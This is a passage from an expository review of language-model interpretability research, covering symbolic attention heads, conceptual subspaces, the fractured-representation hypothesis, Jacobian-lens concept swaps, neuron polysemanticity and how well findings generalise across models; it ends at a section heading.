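Copying transitions does not help when every example uses different words. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A prompt might contain "lamp river lamp" and "cloud seven cloud", followed by "stone apple". The answer is "stone", because each example has the pattern ABA. Neither "stone" nor "apple" appeared earlier, so the model had no transition to copy. Other prompts had the pattern ABB, as in "lamp river river". Llama 3 70B got 95% right after two examples.

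Yang and colleagues traced this ability to three groups of attention heads:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the words in each example and mark the third as a repeat of the first (A) or the second (B).
2. Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, use these marks to predict whether the next word should be an A or a B.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the word with that role in the incomplete example.

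To test the first two groups, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. "Lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Patching the relevant heads' output from one prompt into the other moved the model towards the other rule's answer, so the heads carry information about the word's role and not just the word itself. Removing the most important heads in any of the three groups quickly drove the probability of the correct answer towards zero. The researchers had to remove almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

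The symbolic induction heads mostly differ from the heads that copy transitions. Across all the model's heads, the scores for the two functions had a correlation of only 0.13. Llama 3 70B therefore has a way of following a pattern that does not depend on having seen the particular words together. Its representations of A and B still retain some information about the words themselves, so they are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest this might explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects how well models reason about it.

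Although the words in this task were new, the training data probably contained this kind of rule, since ordinary text has many repeated patterns. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, studied what training has to contain for such a mechanism to develop. They trained small transformers on the two patterns, then edited the activity at the third word by subtracting the average activity for one pattern and adding the average for the other. If the model uses an abstract representation of the pattern, this edit should flip its answer.

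The answers flipped in 5% of cases when the training vocabulary had 100 words, and in nearly all cases when it had 500 or more. With a 100-word vocabulary, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate to 95%. Some models with small vocabularies also developed the abstract mechanism if training continued long after they had learned the task, much like the networks that grokked modular addition.

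In another experiment, Li and Webb gave some words a fixed role during training, so that they appeared only as A or only as B. When every word had a fixed role, the models were still almost perfect on new examples of the same kind, but the flip rate fell from 98% to nearly zero, and models with a small vocabulary failed when the words swapped roles.

A network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100% with varied data, so Li and Webb conclude that the variety of the training data matters more than the architecture. However, their small models are only a partial guide to Llama 3 70B, because these models developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two groups.

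### Concepts from descriptions

The strongest favourable result on in-context inference comes from a task with real words. Xu and colleagues used a reverse dictionary, in which the model reads a description and names the thing described. A prompt might contain up to 48 example pairs, such as "a seat for one person with a back and four legs" and "chair", followed by a description to be named. The answers came from a list of 1,854 everyday objects. Llama 3.1 70B got 75% right after one example and 88% after 24.

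From about the middle layer onwards, the model arranged the concepts in much the same way across layers. Xu and colleagues identified the set of directions these layers share and called it a conceptual subspace. Different sets of examples also produced more similar arrangements as the sets grew larger.

To find out whether the model uses this subspace, they corrupted part of the prompt and then restored only the part of the activity that lies within the subspace:

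$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}} - h_{\text{corrupted}})$$

The matrix *P* keeps the part of a vector inside the subspace and removes the rest. They measured how much of the correct word's lost log-probability the patch recovered. For example, if corruption lowers the log-probability from −0.5 to −4.5 and the patch raises it to −0.9, the patch has recovered 3.6 of the 4 points lost, or 90%.

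At the best layer, the patch recovered about 91% of the loss when the descriptions in the examples were corrupted, about 88% when the words paired with them were corrupted, and 98% when the final description was corrupted. Random subspaces of the same size did much worse. Keeping only the conceptual subspace preserved most of the model's performance at most layers. Deleting the subspace clearly reduced performance but did not eliminate it, so the model must also have other ways of reaching the answer.

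The high recovery shows that later layers use the information in the subspace. But the patched activity may already have contained the answer, as with the shared arithmetic neurons.

The transfer experiment is better evidence of a stable structure. Xu and colleagues took the difference between the model's activity for two concepts under one set of examples, rotated it to fit the activity under a second set, and added it to the model's activity under that second set. This moved the model's answer from one concept towards the other almost as strongly as a difference taken from the second set itself. They fitted the rotation on some concepts and tested it on others, so the relations between concepts must be similar under both sets. The effects were weaker in smaller models.

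This counts against the second premise for Llama 3.1 70B on this task, because the representation is stable across contexts and used in the computation. But the model had almost certainly learned about these objects, and probably similar descriptions of them, during training, so the examples in the prompt specified how to use concepts it had already learned.

### Noticing a hidden switch

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) gave people and models a task in which prior knowledge helped less. In each trial they saw one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and chose left or right. A correct choice earned $25 or $5, and a wrong one earned nothing. From time to time, without warning, the correct choice reversed for all four words.

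Someone who understands that all the choices reverse together needs only one mistake to correct all four, while someone who learns each word separately has to make a mistake on each. So once the switch had caused a mistake, Zeng and Wang looked at the next word that had not yet appeared since the switch. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on these trials was reliably better than chance.

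Models showed inference less often than people. Open-weight models showed it in only 16% of sessions, though larger models did better than smaller ones. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the open-weight models.

The comparison probably overstates how well people infer the switch, because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for accuracy below 80%. The choices reversed after about 24 trials on average, so a person who learned each word separately and made no other mistakes would make four errors in 24 trials and score about 83%. A few careless errors would have excluded that person. Someone who inferred the switch would make one error and score about 96%. The models only had to do better than chance just before each switch, which is a much easier test.

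When models did infer the switch, their activity represented the correct set of choices more abstractly, in a way that carried over better from some words to others. Zeng and Wang trained a linear probe to detect which set of choices was currently correct, using trials with two of the words, and tested it on trials with the other two. It was 85% accurate in sessions that showed inference and 75% accurate in the rest. In the sessions that showed inference, the change in activity between the two sets of choices also pointed in a more similar direction for different words. The models represented the words themselves almost perfectly in both kinds of session.

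They then trained models to make these directions more parallel, without training them to predict the correct choices. The share of sessions that showed inference rose from 16% to 43%. The training worked when applied to middle or higher layers but had little effect when applied to lower ones. Training the models to predict complete sequences from the task raised the share to 76% and also made the directions more parallel, although the training objective did not involve them.

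This is fairly good evidence that the abstract arrangement helps with inference and doesn't just occur alongside it. However, the researchers had to label the task's hidden state to train the directions, so the training also gave the models information about how the task works. It is not known whether the same training would help a model infer the structure of a different task.

### Why the verdicts differ

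These studies reached opposite verdicts partly because they required models to do different things with the prompt.

| Study | What is new in the prompt | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | The layout of the words | Continue the walk, for which copying is enough |
| Lepori and colleagues | The layout and a rule for moving across it | Reconstruct the layout, find the direction and apply the rule |
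| Yang and colleagues | The words in each pattern | Apply a simple pattern to other words |
| Xu and colleagues | The examples and the description | Find a concept it already knows |
| Zeng and Wang | The words, their correct choices and the switches | Reverse several choices after one mistake |

In the reverse dictionary task, the model had already learned the relations between concepts in training, and the examples had the same format as the question. In the grid task, it had to build the relations from the prompt and then use them in a way that had no example in the walk. A model can therefore succeed at the first task and fail at the second. Yang and colleagues' patterns fall in between, because the words are arbitrary but the only relation the model needs is whether two words are the same.

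The second premise is false for Llama 3.1 70B's representations of familiar objects, but close to true for the grids that Gemma 3 and OLMo-2 learned from a prompt. Their representations of the grids were accurate enough to plot, but the models mostly could not use them to apply a new rule.

Model size may also explain part of the difference. Lepori and colleagues examined the internals of models with at most 27 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues and Xu and colleagues got their favourable results mainly from models with 70 billion. Xu and colleagues found stronger effects in larger models, as did Zeng and Wang. No study tested the same model on both an invented layout and a set of familiar concepts, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the model. Running the grid rules on Llama 3.1 70B, and editing its map while it applies them, would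 help separate the two.

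## Shared concepts and disconnected copies

A concept is unified if a model uses the same mechanism for it in every context, and fractured if the model uses different mechanisms in different contexts. The model can answer correctly either way, so correct answers don't show whether the concept is unified or fractured. Suppose an assistant at a market stall learned to add up fruit bills from one teacher and vegetable bills from another. The totals may be right for years, but when the owner shows the assistant a quicker way to add up fruit bills, the vegetable bills take as long as before.

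### Two networks that draw the same skull

In their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, Kumar and colleagues propose that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to split single concepts into disconnected pieces. The pieces also tend to become entangled, so mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. In an entangled image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background.

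Their main evidence comes from small image networks, not language models. Each network can draw only one image. It takes a pixel's two coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Every neuron also has a value at each pixel, so researchers can display those values as an image too.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. They saw 15 images at a time and chose the ones they liked as parents. The software then varied the parents' weights and occasionally added neurons or connections. Most visitors had no fixed target and followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rearranged the skull network into regular layers and gave a copy random weights. They then trained the copy by gradient descent to reproduce the skull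 pixel by pixel, and its skull looks the same as the original.

The neurons differ between the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

A simpler drawing shows how this can happen. Suppose the brightness along a horizontal line should peak at two eyes, at *x* = 3 and *x* = −3. Either of these formulas will do:

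$$\text{unified: } e^{-(|x|-3)^2} \qquad\qquad \text{fractured: } e^{-(x-3)^2} + e^{-(x+3)^2}$$

The values of the unified and fractured formulas never differ by more than about 0.0001, so the drawings would look identical. But changing the 3 to a 4 in the unified formula moves both eyes outwards, while changing one of the 3s in the fractured formula moves only one eye.

Kumar and colleagues tested their networks in much the same way, by varying one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the image in meaningless ways. They chose examples that showed each network at its best and published the rest as well. They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images, and also when they varied the weights in random directions instead of one by one.

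This is strong evidence that two networks can behave identically and have very different internals, but weaker evidence about the cause. Picbreeder's visitors chose among slightly altered copies of each network, so a network whose alterations still gave attractive images was more likely to have descendants. The process thus favoured the property that the weight test measures, while nothing in the gradient training rewarded it. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Picbreeder's algorithm had to reproduce a given image without human guidance. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

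They predict that fracture will do the most harm where training data is sparse. There, a model has to apply principles it learned elsewhere, which it can't do if those principles are tied to their original contexts. They also expect fracture to impair further learning. If a model has separate arithmetic mechanisms for calculus and physics, learning a better arithmetic method in calculus won't improve its physics.

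The skull networks can't be used to test the prediction about generalisation, because they were trained on every pixel and so have no unfamiliar inputs. Varying a weight shows how easily someone could change the network into a different one, which bears more on the prediction about learning. A more direct test would be to hide most of one side of the skull during training and check whether the network fills it in by symmetry.

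### From pixels to prompts

Kumar and colleagues apply this to language models by comparing a pixel to a prompt and the whole image to a model's responses to all possible prompts. A model could then perform well on every prompt anyone tests and still have fractured internal representations.

The comparison is fair as a warning, but the training differs in important ways. A network that draws one skull has enough capacity to represent the two sides separately, and sharing a mechanism between them would help it little. A language model has to fit trillions of words with limited capacity, so its training is more likely to favor reusing mechanisms. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on very many skulls might learn their common symmetry. Similarly, Li and Webb's small transformers developed a shared mechanism for word patterns when their training data was varied enough.

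Kumar and colleagues also give examples from language models. When they told GPT-3 that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly counted 9 things in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it counted 10 every time. GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but failed in all three trials to do the same with the words in a sentence. Its image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's.

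These examples show inconsistent behaviour, which doesn't have to come from separate mechanisms. In the word task, changing "I" to "You" makes the next word, "am", ungrammatical, and GPT-4o tended to correct it. The model may have found the right positions in both tasks but corrected the grammar instead of following the instruction. A shared mechanism can also receive worse input in one context than in another. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Naganna and colleagues studied multiplied much better in code than in word problems, although it used many of the same neurons for both.

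Consistent behaviour doesn't settle the question either. GPT-4 counts the animals correctly, but Kumar and colleagues suggest this may be because it has unified its counting or because more training data has covered the gaps. If failures count as signs of fracture and successes are compatible with it, only evidence from inside the models can settle the question.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues provide some of that evidence in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Working mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they identified the concepts the model is ready to put into words and tested whether it uses the same representations for other tasks.

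Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how activity in a middle layer tends to affect what the model says later. For each layer ℓ they computed

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{s \,\ge\, t}\;\frac{\partial z_s}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *hₜ* is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *zₛ* is the final layer's vector at position *s*, which is the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that records how a small change to *hₜ* would change *zₛ*. They averaged these matrices over positions and a thousand prompts. To read a vector *h* from layer ℓ, they then computed

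$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\right)$$

where *norm* rescales the vector, *W* with the subscript *U* is the model's own table for turning final vectors into token scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activity disposes the model to say.

Averaging over prompts separates a general tendency from an accident of one prompt. Suppose that moving the activity in one direction raises the score of "France" by 2, 3 and 1 in three prompts. The average effect is 2, so the lens links that direction to France. If another direction changes the score by 6, −3 and −3, the average is zero and the lens doesn't link it to France. The logit lens, which Zhang and colleagues used to find bridge entities, leaves out *J*. It works well in late layers but often gives unreadable results in earlier ones.

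The lens also gives each token a direction at each layer, called its lens vector. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 lens vectors are meaningfully active at once. They use the term "J-space" for the activity that such small combinations of lens vectors can describe. They compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience, through which the brain makes a few selected contents available to many specialised processes.

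### One swap, several questions

If a concept is unified, replacing it once should change the answers to many different questions. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and exchanged France for China in the model's activity. They used

$$h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of *V* are the two lens vectors. Multiplying the activity by *V⁺* gives the amount of each vector it contains, and *σ* swaps the two amounts. If the activity contained 5 units of France and 1 of China, it would contain 1 of France and 5 of China after the swap, and everything at right angles to the two vectors would stay the same. The researchers made the same edit at every position in a band of middle layers, whatever the question. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent.

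The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps per question. The answer that fitted the new concept became the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials, or 53%. Merely disrupting the model would rarely produce the correct new answer, so these rates are good evidence of shared concepts, though about half the trials remain unexplained.

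Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens vector before the edit. Edits worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may miss the directions the model uses for those numbers.

Some representations also serve more than one language. When the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English words "big" and "bigger" appeared in the lens. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long".

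The swaps also work on concepts that the model has to infer. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it must identify the spider. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's activity changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

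The lens vector for "spider" might already contain some of the answer "8", in which case the edit would bypass the model's inference. To check, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers directly and tried each edit at different layers. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has found the number of legs.

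Another control tested whether activity in the J-space matters more than other activity about the same concept. The researchers derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, by averaging the model's activity over suitable prompts and subtracting the average for other concepts. They then split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder, and swapped each part separately in two tasks. In one, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer two-hop questions.

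| What they swapped | New item among the top five answers | New two-hop answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Part outside, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that the remainder works mostly by causing later layers to put the concept back into the J-space. The comparison in the naming task slightly favors the J-space, because the researchers rescaled all the edits to the same size, and the J-space part is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. They therefore showed that the J-space part has more effect for its size, which is a weaker result than having more effect at its natural strength.

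The model's weights also seem suited to sharing representations across computations. In the middle layers, feed-forward blocks amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but hardly amplify the output directions of individual neurons. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues write that the use of one representation in many later computations matches the global availability that their theory of the brain requires. In the same collection, Neel Nanda reports an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

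These results are hard to reconcile with a strong version of the fracture hypothesis, in which each question about France would use a separate copy of the concept. Instead, several different computations use the same concepts. But training had surely paired China with questions about its capital and language many times. The swaps therefore show that familiar operations work on familiar concepts in a common format, but not that a model can apply an operation to a concept when training never paired the two. In Zhang and colleagues' small transformers, a stable representation of the bridge entity was not enough to make such new pairings work.

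### What the model loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. They removed the ten most active lens vectors at each position over a band of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. They tested light, medium and heavy suppression, using a wider band of layers for each heavier level.

Heavy suppression reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. It had little effect on answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, judging whether a sentence is positive or grammatical, finding the odd one out, or extracting an answer from a passage. But performance on analogies, summaries, translation, trivia, simple ciphers and sonnets fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5. Suppression impaired ordinary text prediction much less than two-hop inference. It also reduced performance on school mathematics problems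 less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a division between flexible reasoning and automatic processing, but the format of the tasks may explain part of the result. The model could choose from a few options or copy from the text in most of the tasks it still did well, but had to produce its own words in most of those it got worse at. Lens vectors are by definition directions that lead to words, so removing them might make words harder to retrieve without affecting the reasoning. Keeping the vectors for the most likely next words guards against this for one token, but not for the rest of a summary or a sonnet.

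The targeted swaps are more convincing because the model's answers stayed fluent and specific. In one experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its internal representation of Spanish for that of French while it read the question. When asked what the language was, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it gave the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted among the Spanish ones. The results were similar across eight passages.

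One explanation is that the researchers edited only the question, so the model could still take the language from the passage itself. A second experiment avoided this problem by editing every position. The model had to continue text with line breaks at a regular width, which requires some record of how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the line's length, the numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

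The same quantity therefore guides two behaviours by at least partly different routes. This could be an example of fracture, or the model may keep a single count that the line-breaking mechanism uses directly, and copy it into the J-space when a question requires it. In that case, correcting the count would affect both behaviours.

### The other 93 per cent

The part of a concept's vector inside the J-space accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Because variance is proportional to squared length, a part with that share is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The share was higher for the inferred concepts in two-hop questions, typically 10–15%.

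Some of the model's other activity handles grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most of these features lay outside the J-space, and low-level syntactic ones were especially common among them. Grammar and bookkeeping can't fully explain the 93% of a concept's vector, though. Subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts removes whatever all the prompts have in common, so most of what remains must be specific to the concept. It might include the word's spelling, its typical contexts, and associations that the model uses to predict text without reasoning about them.

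Part of the remainder may also belong to the workspace, because the lens has vectors only for single tokens, and many concepts need several words or have no name. In some layers, feed-forward blocks amplified certain autoencoder features more strongly than lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that their method does not capture the whole workspace.

The low percentage therefore doesn't show that the other 93% of what the model represents about France is fractured or useless. The swaps don't show that it is unified either, because they tested only the J-space, which the researchers had selected for its broad effect on what the model says. A model could have a shared workspace and still have many disconnected mechanisms beneath it.

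### Whether neurons are tangled

Dehaene and colleagues point out that the J-space has no neurons of its own and uses the same ones as the model's other representations. This sharing could lead to the entanglement that Kumar and colleagues describe, and researchers have long thought that it is extensive in language models.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Two neurons can represent three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

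$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = (-0.5,\,0.87), \qquad f_3 = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

When only the first feature is present, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later neuron that ignores negative values recovers the right answer. When the first two features are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two appears at half its true strength. The arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together.

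Superposition would make neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can also be polysemantic for other reasons. For example, if two neurons represent two features with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are at right angles. Kumar and colleagues think that superposition and polysemanticity probably result from fractured and entangled circuits.

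In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence, and that neurons that seem to have unrelated roles have mostly grown from one idea into neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's strong positive and strong negative activity as separate cases. It found one main role in about 90% of cases and two related roles in about 7%. Another 2–4% are not yet explained. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on what counts as one role and how much weak activity is included.

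Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks. Silencing the weakest 92% of neuron activations within those blocks raised prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single or dominant role, but some were truly polysemantic. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same error limit to 23 open models. The share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

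Other work on language models also supports studying neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that describing a model's computation takes about as many neurons as sparse autoencoder features. The evidence from image networks is mixed. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, individual neurons give less complete and less understandable explanations than directions that combine many neurons.

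If the favourable findings hold up, language models are less entangled than researchers feared, but the findings provide much less evidence about whether concepts are fractured. A model with one neuron for counting pencils and another for counting chickens would have two clean neurons but a fractured concept of counting. Cammarata found that as image networks grow, neurons for many specific cars replace a neuron for cars in general. That could be harmless specialisation, or it could mean that the larger network stores its information about cars in several places.

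### Several paths to one fact

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they add to the residual stream. A neuron can respond to many different inputs and add the same thing each time. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

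They also found that models recall facts through several paths. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France, and three paths each add 2 points to "Paris" while "Lyon" has 3 points. Removing one path still leaves Paris ahead 4 to 3, so you have to remove two before the model answers Lyon.

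The three paths are redundant, but they aren't fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense. That term describes pieces that a network uses separately in different contexts, whereas these paths all contribute to the same answer in the same context. The redundancy could even help with unfamiliar inputs. If a typo in "France" weakens a path that depends on the spelling, another path could still recover the country from the rest of the sentence.

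Having several paths to a fact is a problem if they can disagree. Suppose a country moves its capital and a model learns this from a few news reports. If all its paths draw on a shared record, the model will use the new capital when it answers a direct question, writes a travel itinerary or answers a two-hop question. If each path has its own copy, the model may answer the direct question correctly but still put the old capital in the itinerary. Counting the neurons behind one answer can't distinguish these cases. Researchers would have to change the fact in one context and check whether it also changes in the others.

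Models seem to reuse parts across contexts. The "John" neuron contributes to two unrelated facts, and Claude's feature for 6 plus 9 is active in citations and astronomical tables as well as in sums. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during earlier training, so a model can sometimes learn new behaviour without learning new functions.

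Swapping France for China comes closest to the test with the moved capital, because it makes one change and checks several answers. The successful swaps show that those answers depended on a shared representation. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may have used a separate copy of the concept for those questions, or it may have used the shared one along with other paths that still carried information about the original country and outweighed the edit.

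## From the cases studied to language models in general

The third premise is that the models and tasks studied are a fair sample of language models and what they do. Someone could accept the results of every experiment on a board-game network and still doubt that they show much about the systems people now use. That doubt applies to the evidence on both sides, because some of the clearest favourable findings also come from very small networks.

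### The models behind the findings

| Systems | Findings that favour the sceptic | Findings against the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformers trained on one domain (Othello, modular addition, taxi routes, orbits, invented facts) | Many local rules in Othello; taxi models that fail after detours; force predictions that follow no simple law; failure to combine facts met only alone | A board representation that the Othello model uses; addition by rotation; a nearly complete street map in the random-walk taxi model |
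| Open language models with up to 70 billion parameters (Pythia, GPT-J, Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Qwen, GPT-OSS) | Truth that is harder to read in odd wording; narrow rules in arithmetic; word grids that the models mostly can't use | Helices for numbers; abstract word patterns in Llama 3 70B; stable object concepts in Llama 3.1 70B; roles and fillers in GPT-OSS-20b |
| Commercial models examined internally (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and close relatives) | A memorised table for final digits; concept swaps that failed in about half the trials | An addition feature that also works in citations; one swap that changes a country's capital, language and continent |
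| Commercial models tested only on their answers (o3, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and others) | Poor predictions of force from examples; collapse on word-grid rules | More frequent inference of a hidden switch than in open models |

The networks that draw skulls are not in the table because they are not language models.

Much of the evidence that representations don't carry over to new tasks comes from the first row. Training on one task puts little pressure on a network to learn anything that the task doesn't reward. The orbit model, for example, could do its task using only ellipses. A general language model is trained on many different questions about the same subject, so a representation that helps with all of them is more useful to it. This is a reason to expect the two kinds of model to differ, though it does not show that they do.

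The third row has a different weakness. All of it comes from one company's models, and outsiders can't inspect their weights.

The tasks are also unrepresentative. Most of the studies of model internals used short prompts and looked at how the model produced an immediate answer. People now often use models that write out long reasoning, run programs and check the results. A finding about a single pass through the layers may be correct and still describe such a system poorly.

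Even a random sample would have to be fairly large to support a claim about language models in general. If 26% of all models had a certain representation, the probability that ten models picked at random would all lack it is (1 − 0.26)¹⁰, or about 5%. So researchers who found it in none of the ten couldn't rule out that roughly a quarter of all models have it. Models also resemble each other, because developers reuse architectures and data. If the ten came from four families whose members were always alike, the share could be as high as 53% by the same calculation.

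### What carries over between models

In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for choosing a representative sample of language models. The available models exist because of particular commercial or research interests. Any two can differ in architecture, training data or initial random weights, and each of these can affect the mechanisms they develop.

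Trott suggests five ways a finding might carry over from one model to another. Parts of the two models might do the same job, develop at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other parts in the same way, or have a similar geometry. Only the first is necessary for two circuits to count as doing the same thing.

To test this, Trott looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained from nine random starting points, all with the same training data. In all four sizes, these heads tended to develop after about 1,000 training steps, or two billion tokens. Their growth curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads' positions were less consistent. In the smallest model, for example, they tended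 to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the starting point.

This was a deliberately easy case, since almost any language model benefits from knowing the previous token. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the output. But the case suggests that a mechanism is more likely to recur in other models if it works directly on tokens and helps to predict the next one, as the copying heads behind in-context learning do. There is less reason to assume that every model will learn to represent numbers as a helix. Still, more specialised findings sometimes carry over. Beckmann and Queloz cite a 2025 study by Yuan and Søgaard, which found very similar representations of the Othello board in larger and more recent language models.

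Negative findings are harder to extend to other models. Researchers can show that a second model has a mechanism by finding one part that performs its function, but to show that the model lacks the mechanism, they need a reason to think that no part performs that function in any form. A larger model may well have a mechanism that a smaller one lacks. For example, truth probes that failed on negated sentences in Llama-2-7B worked in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

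### From "not found" to "absent"

The same problem arises within a single model. How much a failed search tells us depends on how likely it was to succeed if the representation was there. Let *π* be the probability, before the search, that the representation exists, and *s* the probability that the method would find it if so. Assuming that the method never finds something that isn't there, the probability that the representation exists after a failed search is

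$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)}$$

Suppose that, before a search, the probability *π* that a model has a given representation is 50%. If the method finds 95% of the representations that exist, a failed search lowers that probability to about 5%. If it finds only 30% of them, a failed search lowers it to about 41%.

Researchers rarely know *s*, but they can sometimes test it on a case where they know the answer. Vafa and colleagues did this for one step of their orbit study, by checking that symbolic regression could recover Newton's law from predictions that followed it. They did not similarly check whether fine-tuning would preserve what the orbit model had learned.

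*s* may often be low, because some methods recover only part of a model's activity, and the part can vary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists instability across random starting points as a known problem of sparse autoencoders. Two runs on the same model can therefore produce different features, so a feature's absence from one run is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

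The value of *s* can be close to zero if researchers have the wrong idea of what they are looking for, as with the linear probes for black and white discs in the Othello model and the early analyses of multiplication on a clock.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts that a failed probe is poor evidence that information is absent, since a more capable probe might find it. Yetman recommends trying many probes, but claims that if they all fail, the information is not there. This claim is too strong, because someone who tried a hundred linear probes for black and white discs would have confidently but wrongly concluded that the Othello model did not represent the board.

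In 2025, Quanta Magazine compared the search for world models to the parable of the blind men and the elephant. Researchers look for a coherent world model, such as a representation of an Othello board, and find "a bit of snake here, a chunk of tree there, and some rope". The article uses the parable to suggest that models contain scattered heuristics. But in the parable there is an elephant, and the men miss it because each touches only one part. The story therefore illustrates the limits of interpretability methods at least as well as it describes the models.

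The claim that a model lacks a representation is most convincing when different methods and the model's own answers all support it. This was roughly the case when Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would end up after a longer walk.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

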